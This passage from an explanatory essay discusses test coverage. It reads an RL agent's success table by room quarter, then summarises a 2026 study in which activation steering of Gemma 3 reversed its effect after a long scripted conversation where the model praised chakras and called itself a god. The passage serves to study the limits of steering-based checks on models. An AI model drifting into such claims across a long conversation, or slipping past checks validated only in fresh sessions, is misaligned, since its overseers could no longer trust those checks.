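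| Position of the reward | Trained on the whole room | Trained on the south only |
|---|---|---|
| South | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| West | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| East | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| North | 0.985 | 0.230 |

If rewards were equally common in all four quarters, the second agent would succeed about 61% of the time. That figure is a weighted average of the last column, but nobody could have calculated it from the original test, which contained no information about three of the four quarters. Déletang and colleagues observe that performance fell with distance from the south, and they suggest dividing the room more finely to find out where the agent fails. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because east and west are equally far from the south but their success rates differ by 20 percentage points.

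For a language model, the conversation so far can be a condition that the test left out. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that steering Google's Gemma 3 along one direction in its activations pushed its answers to factual questions towards "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. They then had the model read a long scripted conversation in which it appeared to praise the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. After this conversation, steering in the same direction moved its answers to questions about chakras towards "no".

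After another long conversation, about whether the model was conscious, steering had much the same effect as with no conversation. So a long conversation does not always reverse the effect, and a check that succeeds in one long conversation may fail in another. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and did not establish what causes the reversal. An engineer who measures an effect only in fresh sessions has no data on long conversations, and she can't fill that gap by weighting her results by the length of real conversations.
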